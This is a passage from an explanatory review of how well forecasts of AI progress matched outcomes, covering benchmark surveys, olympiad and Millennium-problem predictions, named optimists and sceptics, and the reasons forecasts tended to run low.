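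Knowing a benchmark well did not guarantee an accurate forecast. The Epoch AI researcher who analysed the survey had written in May 2025 that he expected the FrontierMath record to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and had thought 75% was a reasonable forecast.

### LEAP's forecasts of FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro

LEAP's experts were much more cautious than the AI Digest's respondents. Murphy and colleagues report that in the panel's first surveys, in 2025, the median expert expected the FrontierMath record to be 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. Todd, who is on the panel, reports that the record had reached 94% by September 2026.

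The 94% does not quite settle the question, because it is on Epoch AI's corrected benchmark and LEAP's rules fall back on the April 2025 version. If the answer key was wrong for every problem that Epoch AI later fixed or removed, a model that solved everything correctly would score 57% on the old version, and the experts' 75% would officially be too high. Not every faulty problem had a wrong answer in the key, so the highest possible score is probably above 57%. Whatever the official result, models can already solve far more of the sound problems than the median expert expected for 2030.

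*LiveCodeBench Pro* is a benchmark of programming contest problems, with new ones added regularly to limit contamination. *LiveCodeBench Pro* reports that, at launch, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best score on the hard problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

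GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, reaching the median forecast for 2030 about five years early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or more. Todd gives a figure of 53% by the end of 2025. Both could be right, because the problem set changes and the institute gave 33% only as a minimum. The institute's figure is safer to use until it publishes the final result. The experts' forecast of 14% was far too low on either figure.

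The hard set is small, so a single problem changes a score a lot. According to a reader's comment under the institute's announcement, it had 15 problems at the time, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. Before GPT-5.2, the leading models had each solved one problem, but not the same one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, which is a real improvement for a single model, but only two of the five had not been solved before.

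### Forecasts of time horizons

In the LEAP survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. This exceeded the public's forecast and was slightly below the other two, with almost eight months of the year left.

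The experts' median implies that the horizon would double about every seven months:

8.4 months ÷ log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 7.1 months

This is a little slower than the long-run trend since 2019, and much slower than recent progress. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Extending the baseline at those rates gives 5.5 to 6.4 hours for the end of 2026. Todd forecast six hours, with a range of roughly five to nine, and considered this on track in October.

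The groups differed more on when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037. This is one of the few AI questions on which superforecasters expected faster progress than experts.

Cotra made a similar forecast about the 50% horizon. In January 2026 the longest on record was about five hours, from Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She allowed for some acceleration and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

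Cotra's revised view rests on less certain data than her original one. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. By May METR could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. That is above Cotra's 20th percentile, but METR may never be able to determine whether models passed 24 hours in 2026, let alone 100.

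Her January forecasts were far too low on one measure of AI progress but may turn out to be close on another. She predicted that the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be 169 at the end of 2026, and in September Epoch AI projected 169.9.

The AI Digest's survey for 2026 includes a question about how fast METR's time horizon is doubling. The question will resolve on data as of 31 December. Traders in a Manifold market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, at one point gave a 70% chance to a doubling time under 4.5 months.

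At least one prominent scenario predicted faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes AI systems automating AI research within a few years. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same group, estimates that events have moved about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, so a development placed a year away would have taken 13 to 17 months. The group was assessing its own work, and the scenario was the single course of events it considered most likely, not a median forecast. Still, very few forecasts made in early 2025 were that accurate.

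### The record in one table

| Forecasters | Measure and deadline | Forecast and outcome | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament, from 2019 | Benchmark questions resolved by June 2023 | Too low on average | Wide variation between questions |
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7%; outcome 50.3% | Outcome in the far upper tail |
| Hypermind, 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1%; outcome about 68% | Outcome in the far upper tail |
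| Hypermind, 2021 | Video recognition, June 2022 | 73.0%; outcome somewhat higher | Outcome towards the upper edge |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Altered images, June 2022 | 70.4%; outcome somewhat lower | Outcome towards the lower edge |
| Steinhardt, 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | Slightly above the outcome of 69.6% | Outcome at his 41st percentile |
| Steinhardt, 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | Slightly below the outcome | Outcome at his 66th percentile |
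| XPT, 2022 | MATH, 2024 | Below the outcome | Experts gave the outcome 21.4%, superforecasters 9.3% |
| XPT, 2022 | MMLU, 2024 | Below the outcome | Experts 25%, superforecasters 7.2% |
| XPT, 2022 | QuALITY, 2024 | Below the outcome | Experts 43.5%, superforecasters 20.1% |
| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1; outcome 1.13 | 87% of the 80% ranges held the outcome |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40%; outcome 40.7% | 77% held it |
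| AI Digest survey | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60%; outcome 72.6% | 86% held it |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62%; outcome 82% | 70% held it |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88%; outcome 80.9% | 87% held it |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14%; at least 33% | Outcome at or above their median for 2030 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75%; 94% by September 2026 on the corrected version | 23% had a median of 90% or more |
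| LEAP experts, 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours; 3.1 hours by May | Medians of the three groups ran from 3 to 3.5 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours; at least 16 hours by May | 20th to 80th percentile: 15 to 40 hours |

The last three rows are still open, and the Metaculus row combines many questions. In the other 15 rows, the forecast was too low 12 times and too high three times. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, at least 12 of the 15 forecasts would be too low only about 2% of the time. The errors are not independent, since three of the rows concern MATH, three concern MMLU, and scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Two of the 12 low forecasts, on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, were nearly exact. The forecasts clearly leaned low, but the count overstates how certain this is.

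The forecasts are easier to compare as shares of the improvement that took place. Hypermind's forecasters expected the MATH record to rise by 5.8 points in the first year, which was 13% of the actual 43.4-point gain. LEAP's experts anticipated at most 28% of the gain on LiveCodeBench Pro, measured from a starting score of one problem in 15. The AI Digest's respondents anticipated 57% of the gain on Cybench, 74% on OSWorld, and well over 90% on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected about 27% more improvement than occurred, measured from the 55% score that early respondents saw, or 77% more, measured from the 71.7% that later respondents saw.

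LEAP's forecasts are strong evidence that forecasters had not largely corrected themselves by 2025 in response to the MATH result. The AI Digest's respondents, answering around the start of 2025, predicted a FrontierMath record of 40% by the end of that year. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and was still more optimistic than most of the panel. So most LEAP panelists expected a lower score than the AI Digest's respondents did, even though they answered more than half a year later and were forecasting a date a year further away. The difference between the two groups affected the forecasts more than anything forecasters in general seem to have learned in between.

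## How accurate forecasts of landmark achievements have been

One benchmark result gives some idea of how wrong a forecaster was, because the forecast can miss by three points or by 40. A landmark either happens by the deadline or it doesn't, so it helps to compare different people's forecasts of the same event. Quite a few people gave numerical forecasts for olympiad gold and the Millennium Prize Problems.

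### Olympiad gold

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about the risks of advanced AI, disagreed over how soon an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Christiano set out the terms of their bet the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold within the contestants' time limits between 2022 and 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. Yudkowsky objected to the IMO Grand Challenge's open-source rule because a company might have a gold-medal system and keep it private.

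They had no money at stake. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit, a number that comes from the ratio of the probabilities the two men gave to the actual outcome:

- gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky
- no gold: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

By this arithmetic, someone who had trusted Christiano and Yudkowsky equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal. Christiano first wrote this himself, then moved it to a footnote and added that neither of them had thought carefully enough about the question to justify such a large change.

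The July 2025 scores settled the bet, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades public predictions, lists Yudkowsky's forecast as a hit. That grade is generous, because Yudkowsky gave gold a 16% chance and kept that figure even though Christiano had suggested he raise it to earn more credit. His forecast was better than Christiano's, but both men thought gold was unlikely.

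So did nearly everyone else who gave a number in 2022. The XPT's domain experts gave 8.6%, almost the same as Christiano, and its superforecasters gave 2.3%. One reader of Christiano's post believed that most people in deep learning would give more than 16%. Christiano guessed that most AI academics would side with him, and the XPT result suggests he was right.

Christiano at first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week, without any news about AI, after looking up old problems and medal cutoffs and noticing that some years are easy for a machine. A reader who had served on the jury of a similar contest gave 2015 as an example, when a program built for certain types of algebra, geometry and number theory might have scored 35 points without solving the hardest problem. Christiano expected that if an AI won gold, it would probably be a conventional theorem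 prover in a lucky year. The systems that won were general language models writing ordinary prose, so he must have thought a win of that kind was even less likely than 8%.

His forecast for the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that usually picked problem 6, was more accurate. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve it by 2025. The models that won gold that year all failed on problem 6, and the perfect scores came only in 2026.

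Traders on Manifold were much more optimistic than the XPT's participants. A market opened there soon after Christiano's post, and one trader pushed its price from 58% to 40%, convinced that bets against gold were underpriced. On 12 July 2025, shortly before the announcements, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45%. These prices were far closer to the outcome than the XPT's 2.3% and 8.6%, but the early ones don't deserve much weight, since one person could move them by 18 points. The same trader complained that the bet would tie up money for years, which discourages people from correcting long-range prices. Another Manifold market on the 2025 contest, mentioned earlier, stood at 77% at one point, so traders on the site either disagreed considerably about nearly the same event or changed their minds.

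The 2025 result doesn't settle how good the Metaculus median of June 2026 was, since that was for an open-source system.

Christiano had argued that the bet would reveal little about extrapolating trends, because AI theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. OpenAI described one afterwards in its announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, which lists GSM8K, MATH, the AIME and the IMO as problems that take top humans about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes each. This tenfold progression would be stronger evidence of a predictable trend if someone had published it before the IMO result.

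### Open mathematical problems

Forecasts about open problems were further off. According to Todd, the median estimate in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of researchers was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem, in about 2054. The researchers answered three months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Less famous problems might also have counted, so AI may have met the description in May 2026, when it resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. It certainly did in November, when it resolved the Riemann hypothesis. Either way, the median was about 28 years too late.

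LEAP's experts forecast the same kind of event between 18 August and 15 September 2025, when they could already take the olympiad gold into account. The median expert in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave a 10% chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Computer scientists, industry employees, economists and policy specialists gave similar answers, as did the 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

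The experts disagreed much more with one another than these groups did. A quarter of them gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the most optimistic tenth gave 95% or more and the most pessimistic tenth gave 10% or less.

Someone who knew nothing about AI could have calculated figures close to the medians for 2027 and 2030. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem in the 25 years since the list appeared, a rate of about 4% a year. If that rate continued, the chance of another solution would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. Until 2030, the median expert therefore expected AI to help solve these problems about as often as people had solved them without it. Some panellists cited the rate of past solutions, but nothing indicates that most did this calculation.

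Others were partly forecasting the Clay Institute's procedures. Many who gave low probabilities thought the institute's two-year wait made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible. If the question requires a prize, its 2027 part will resolve "no" despite the Riemann proof, and a forecast of 10% will score well for reasons unrelated to what AI can do.

Superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute later gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about six weeks before that deadline. On its own, 10% was not absurd for so short a period, and it was well above the historical rate. But this was the third time superforecasters had given 10% or less to a mathematical result that AI then achieved. The other two were olympiad gold and LEAP's 2027 question, though the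 latter counts only if it doesn't depend on the prize.

Understanding AI also reports that Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. He gave no probability, so his guess can't be scored as a forecast. Still, he is a leading expert on the subject, and his guess was 24 years too late.

Metaculus users were more optimistic. In January 2025 they gave a 58% chance of yes on *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which counts solutions by anyone. In November 2025 they gave 38% on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). Multiplying the two gives about a 22% chance of a solution by AI before 2028, roughly double LEAP's figure. This calculation is crude, because the forecasts are ten months apart and a solution that came soon would be more likely than average to come from an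 AI.

Manifold's prices for when a Millennium Prize Problem will be solved are hard to reconcile. In July 2025, a small market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, gave a 55% chance to the years 2025 to 2029. In February 2026, the prices listed beside *Which Millenium Problems will be among the last 3 to be solved?* were 27% for AI solving one by the end of 2028 and 8% for anyone solving one in 2026. AI models had improved in those seven months, so the lower prices probably reflect different traders more than new evidence.

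In December 2025, Alex Wissner-Gross of the Moonshots podcast predicted that AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2026, most likely Navier–Stokes. *Assessing the Moonshots 2026 Predictions* (Frey, 2025) gave this a 15% chance. Wissner-Gross named the right year and, if OpenAI's proof holds, the right problem. This is the most impressive single prediction here, but he and his four co-hosts made a batch of bold predictions, including a hundredfold increase in the size of the largest AI models, so its success is weaker evidence of skill than if it had been their only prediction.

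| Forecast | Event | Probability or date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved problem, such as a Millennium problem | Median about 2054 |
| Metaculus, January 2025 | Anyone solves another Millennium problem before 2028 | 58% |
| Manifold, July 2025 | AI solves one in 2025–2029 | 55% |
| LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | AI solves one or substantially assists by 2027 | 10% |
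| isinlor's question, November 2025 | AI solves the next one | 38% |
| Frey, December 2025 | AI solves one in 2026 | 15% |
| Manifold, February 2026 | Anyone solves one in 2026 | 8% |
| Manifold, February 2026 | AI solves one by the end of 2028 | 27% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Anyone solves a further one by the end of 2026 | 10% |

Todd calls his own forecast, 7% by December 2027, "woefully off". It was lower than the median expert's, although he had been more optimistic than most of the panel about benchmarks.

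### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has also surveyed researchers about dozens of less spectacular milestones, such as translating as well as a fluent person or beating the best players at StarCraft. A 2023 review in Planned Obsolescence found that the 2016 respondents were reasonably well calibrated overall, but tended to expect progress too early in games and robotics and too late in language and programming. As in the Metaculus tournament, these errors partly cancelled out.

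The 2022 respondents, who answered a few months before ChatGPT appeared, did worse. They expected AI to need years to write an essay for a high-school history class or answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert. Within months, according to the same review, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both.

The reviewers judged these milestones themselves, since nobody had appointed a judge. Their verdict on the history essay is easy to accept, because GPT-4 was by then doing reasonably well in university courses. Many milestones are harder to judge, as Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote that review, found when she scored ten of her own forecasts for 2026 in Planned Obsolescence (2026). In January she had chosen five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. The table gives her verdicts as of 13 August.

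| Area | 80% task | Status | 20% task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Nearly | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
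| Designing games | Make a passable visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 IMO | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Whether a landmark has been achieved can depend on whether speed counts. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over months, much longer than a child would need. A month later, Claude Fable finished a similar Pokémon game in about 50 hours, close to the time a child would need.

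The birthday party raises a different problem, which is whether "can do" means that somebody has shown it or that somebody probably could. Cotra had two AI models help with the scoring. One model's answer was that an AI had probably organised such a party somewhere without anyone documenting it, and the other's was that the milestone probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards the second view but recorded the result as unclear, because an AI might manage the job if someone spent more on the software and computation than a party is worth. A judge needs to decide in advance which meaning applies. Requiring a documented case is stricter and will make some milestones look later than they were, but different people can check the same case.

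By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics. When Cotra announced that her forecast about AI writing a mathematics paper had failed, several people replied that the agents still couldn't explain their work well enough to write one. They were right about the wording, because the forecast specified writing a paper from scratch. But Cotra had mainly been thinking of the mathematics, and she considers the milestone reached "in spirit".

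Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her verdicts don't clearly support that. If her probabilities were right, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By mid-August it had clearly completed two of the easier tasks and probably a third, and one harder task was in dispute. With four and a half months left, her forecasts could have been either well calibrated or too cautious. She judged progress to be well ahead of her forecasts only in mathematics.

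### Bets

A bet requires both sides to agree on the terms in advance. In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who expected general AI soon. Their milestones included more than 90% on MATH without a calculator, more than 80% on every subject in MMLU, an IMO gold medal, a very expensive training run, and a robot that could wash the dishes and put them away without breaking any.

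By the end of 2025, AI had reached at least two of these milestones, the MATH score and (leaving aside the Grand Challenge's stricter rules) olympiad gold. One reader who worked with robots had sided with Barnett and Besiroglu and expected neither to happen by 2030. He was probably right that 90% on MATH would take significant algorithmic improvements, but he didn't foresee that they would arrive within about three years.

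*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a public bet with Michael Vassar on terms like those of the Metaculus question, but without its open-source condition. The July 2025 results should therefore have been enough for the author to win. The bettors named the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz to settle any disagreement.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for an event to bet on that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano didn't, but they found no clear disagreement that would be resolved in time. They settled on the olympiad, although Christiano had never worked on theorem proving and thought the result would have little bearing on their deeper disagreements. He did write down in advance how a gold medal would change his mind, which made it harder for him to explain the result away later. For example, it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to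 about 40%.

### Named optimists and sceptics

The same rules can apply to optimists and sceptics. A claim is right only if, by its own deadline, it had come true exactly as worded. It gets no verdict if fair-minded people with all the evidence could still disagree about whether it came true. The table uses the AI Forecast Ledger's wording for the claims by Amodei, Musk, Altman and LeCun.

| Who | Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
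|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code | 2025 | Wrong, if he meant software in general |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI is smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Wrong on a strict reading |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Too vague |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | His company and a team of mathematicians solve a Millennium problem | About July 2026 | Wrong |
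| Alex Wissner-Gross | AI solves a Millennium problem | End of 2026 | Right, if OpenAI's proof holds |
| President of the Clay Institute | AI is "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems | None | Wrong on any ordinary reading |
| Gary Marcus, AI critic | A forecast of rapid progress in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | Unclear | Probably wrong |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Human-level AI is a decade away | Mid-2030s | Open |

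Of the forecasts that missed, Hassabis's came closest. In January 2025 he said that Google DeepMind was "close to solving" a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, within a year or a year and a half. OpenAI announced its solution in September 2026, about two months after that period ended. He was wrong about who would solve it and slightly wrong about when, but his statement was a much better guide to what was coming than the median expert's forecast. LEAP's more optimistic panellists cited it as evidence. Traders were unconvinced, and Manifold's very small market *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* stood at 22% at one point.

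Some of LEAP's more sceptical panellists made the opposite choice. One quoted Martin Bridson, the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from serious work on the problems. OpenAI released its proof 15 months later. By December 2026, Bridson was comparing mathematics to the canary in the coal mine, an early warning of what AI would do to the rest of science and society, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*.

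Marcus's remark was about a forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, in July 2025. Todd credits Schmidt as one of the few people who predicted that AI would soon solve important open problems in mathematics. Events were much closer to Schmidt's view than to Marcus's, though whether Schmidt was right in every detail depends on his exact terms.

As of 4 September 2026, one of the Ledger's five settled forecasts had proved correct. That makes AI forecasters look far too optimistic, the opposite of the record on benchmarks. But the Ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which tend to be extreme. Optimistic forecasts also tend to be settled sooner, because a prediction that something will happen within a year can be proved wrong after a year, while a prediction that it is a decade away may stay unsettled for most of that decade. All five settled forecasts said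 AI would do something soon, and LeCun's was still pending.

Todd estimates a milder bias, finding the company leaders only a little too optimistic. He suggests that someone who assumed their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done well. This is a judgment across many statements, and any particular claim that missed its deadline was still wrong.

### Claims too vague to grade

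The claim "AI agents join the workforce" gives no number, so a generous reader might accept one company paying for one programming agent, while a strict reader might require an effect on national employment figures. The Ledger counts the claim as missed, but someone else could reasonably count it as fulfilled. "Smarter than any human" doesn't specify a test. It had been true for decades if it means better at something, but it was clearly false at the end of 2025 if it means better at everything, because no AI had organised a full-sized wedding even by the following August.

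A grader can also change a vague claim by making it precise. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The Ledger marks this wrong because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. The increase is a good reason to reject his advice about training, but it doesn't settle his prediction that software would read scans better than radiologists by 2021, because hospitals may keep hiring radiologists for many reasons.

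Some claims about future events include no date. After the Riemann announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that the hypothesis was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used it in *Superintelligence* in 2014, in a story about an AI that converts the solar system into computing hardware to find a proof. Neither the story nor the warning included a probability or a year for the proof, so the proof doesn't count for or against either man's forecasting record.

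## Why forecasts missed, and what has been tried to correct them

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress on benchmarks and open mathematical problems have since offered several explanations. Almost any of these can account for a miss after the fact, so a good explanation should also fit the forecasts that were accurate and those that were too high, such as the ones for SWE-bench Verified.

### Extrapolating percentages in a straight line

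Todd blames some of his errors on not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, the first rise is 0.71 and the second is 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. A forecaster who sees a score rise by two points and expects the same again may therefore underestimate the next rise, which could be ten points.

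At the end of 2025, the record on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 was 40.7%. A year earlier it was about 24%, the score OpenAI had just announced for o3. A forecaster could have used that rise to project the record nine months ahead.

- **Straight line:** the record rose by 16.7 points in a year, so nine months should add 12.5 points, for a forecast of 53%.
- **Log-odds:** 24% is −1.15 and 40.7% is −0.38, a rise of 0.78 before rounding. Three quarters of that is 0.58, which takes the record to 0.21, or 55%.

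The forecaster had at least two other starting figures to choose from, and that choice matters a great deal here, while the choice of scale hardly does.

| Record taken as the base | Straight line | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 24% (OpenAI's figure for o3) | 53% | 55% |
| 18.7% (Epoch AI's highest figure for o3) | 57% | 61% |
| 2% (the record just before o3) | 70% | 91% |

The reported score in September 2026 was about 94%. Switching from the 24% base to the 2% base adds 17 points to the straight-line forecast and more than 35 to the log-odds one. The 91% forecast looks obvious only in hindsight, because in December 2025 there was a reasonable case for either base. A forecaster could have started from 24% because it was the latest record at the start of the year and o3's jump might have been a one-off. Someone who thought such jumps were a normal part of progress would have started from 2%.

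The 94% also comes from the problem set that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026, while the earlier scores come from the uncorrected set. If a fifth of the old answers were wrong, which is only an assumption, the 2%, 24% and 40.7% would become 2.5%, 30% and 51%. The log-odds forecast would then be 67% from the higher base and 94% from the lower one.

If straight-line thinking were the main cause of the misses, forecasts would be much too low for benchmarks that start near zero and too high for those approaching their maximum, because the two scales nearly agree in the middle of the range and differ more near the ends. MATH and LiveCodeBench Pro, which both started below 10%, fit this pattern well. SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was too high, also fits. Cybench doesn't, because it started at 35% and the median forecast was still 20 points too low.

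Revenue is a clearer counterexample. The AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many had assumed exponential growth, expecting revenue to double or triple in a year, but their growth rate was too low. Epoch AI points out that the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

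### Expecting the older trend to return

Todd chose a midpoint between the older trend and the faster one in many of his forecasts. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a forecast halfway between the old rate of 8.3 points a year and the new rate of 15.5 would be 3.6 points too low after a year, which is less than three months of progress at the new rate. That error is small on the index, but a similar lag can cause a large error on a single benchmark. If a benchmark is rising as fast as FrontierMath did from the 2% base, a forecast three months behind will be 49% when the result is 70%.

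This explanation fits LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon in 2026, which implied roughly the old doubling time, and it may fit the revenue forecasts. It can't explain Hypermind's forecast for MATH in 2021, because the benchmark was new and forecasters had no older trend to fall back on. The AI Digest's respondents faced the same uncertainty as Todd around the start of 2025, yet their medians were nearly exact on two benchmarks and too high on a third. Most of them already expected rapid progress, so they had less reason to forecast a slowdown.

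### Treating a benchmark as harder than it was

Saying that forecasters overestimated a benchmark's difficulty for AI can easily just restate that their forecasts were too low. The reasons they wrote down beforehand are more useful evidence. A few dozen of the AI Digest's respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. Some said the tasks looked hard and did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Others misjudged what companies would publish rather than how hard the tasks were, because they expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking benchmark.

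Another of the survey's questions shows more precisely how people overrate difficulty. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025, and it did. A model could meet OpenAI's definition of high risk either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that inventing a new threat would be hard, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but they underestimated how much models could help beginners.

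Misjudging difficulty can't explain every miss, since forecasters who examined SWE-bench Verified made the opposite mistake and predicted scores that were too high. They argued that its programming tasks suited reasoning models especially well and that scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and was puzzled that the record stopped at 80.9%.

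### Leaving no room for new methods

A forecaster who imagines only gradual improvements to today's systems will miss what a new technique makes possible. In his olympiad forecast, for example, Christiano expected any winner to be a conventional theorem prover.

New methods explain much less of the error in forecasts that start from a trend. A line fitted just before reasoning models appeared was only slightly too low for the following year, even though, as Ho and colleagues note, every model that advanced the frontier of their index after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Earlier inventions had helped produce the old trend, so extending it assumed that developers would keep inventing new methods at about the usual rate. New methods also do little to explain why LEAP's experts underestimated LiveCodeBench Pro, since OpenAI had released its first reasoning model more than a year before they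 made their forecasts.

### Which questions people ask

Benchmark designers look for problems that current models fail, and AI companies then work to raise the scores. Scores on the benchmarks in a forecasting survey therefore tend to rise faster than AI improves in general, and a forecaster who relies on a general sense of progress will predict scores that are too low.

If this explanation is right, forecasts should also be too high on quantities that no AI company is trying to raise. The Metaculus tournament fits, since Prieto found that its crowd's forecasts were too low on benchmarks and too high on research papers and computing power. In Hypermind's contest, forecasts were far too low on mathematics and too high on robustness to altered images. That fits if developers put less effort into robustness than into mathematics, which seems likely, though the contest didn't measure it.

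The AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and the figure was about 0.6%. A few forecast more than 5% because they expected people to become alarmed about job losses and safety. Epoch AI suspects that most respondents just picked a small round number.

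AI forecasters have a mixed record on economic effects, which they are often said to overestimate. Revenue forecasts have mostly been too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may prove too high. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he says they have been right.

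SWE-bench Verified is the hardest case to explain by question selection. Anthropic often put its score first when announcing a model, and some developers worked solely on raising it. Respondents cited this pressure as a reason for high forecasts, yet the forecast of 88% was still too high. Faulty tests may have held the score down. Even so, question selection explains more of the record than any other cause, because it fits most of the errors on benchmarks as well as those on revenue and public concern.

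### Trends, corrections and crowds

The easiest remedy is to start with a trend line and depart from it only for a stated reason. Individual XPT participants were no more accurate than simple trend extrapolation, so many of them could have used it without losing accuracy. Todd says that his forecasts improved once he used the faster trend and the right scale, though few of those later forecasts have resolved. But extrapolation depends on the forecaster's choices. In the FrontierMath example, a forecaster can get almost any answer between 53% and 91% by choosing the base and the scale, so it helps to publish several trend lines in advance.

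Another idea is to assume that forecasts are too low and raise them. On OSWorld, the AI Digest's median forecast gain was 74% of the actual gain. Multiplying all five of its forecast gains by 1.35 to correct for an error of that size would have improved the forecasts for OSWorld and Cybench but worsened the other three. The Cybench forecast would have risen from 62% to 71%, against a result of 82%. But the FrontierMath forecast, which was almost exact, would have risen to 53%, the RE-Bench forecast would have overshot, and the SWE-bench Verified forecast would have been nearly 100%.

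Averaging more people's forecasts helps only with errors they don't share:

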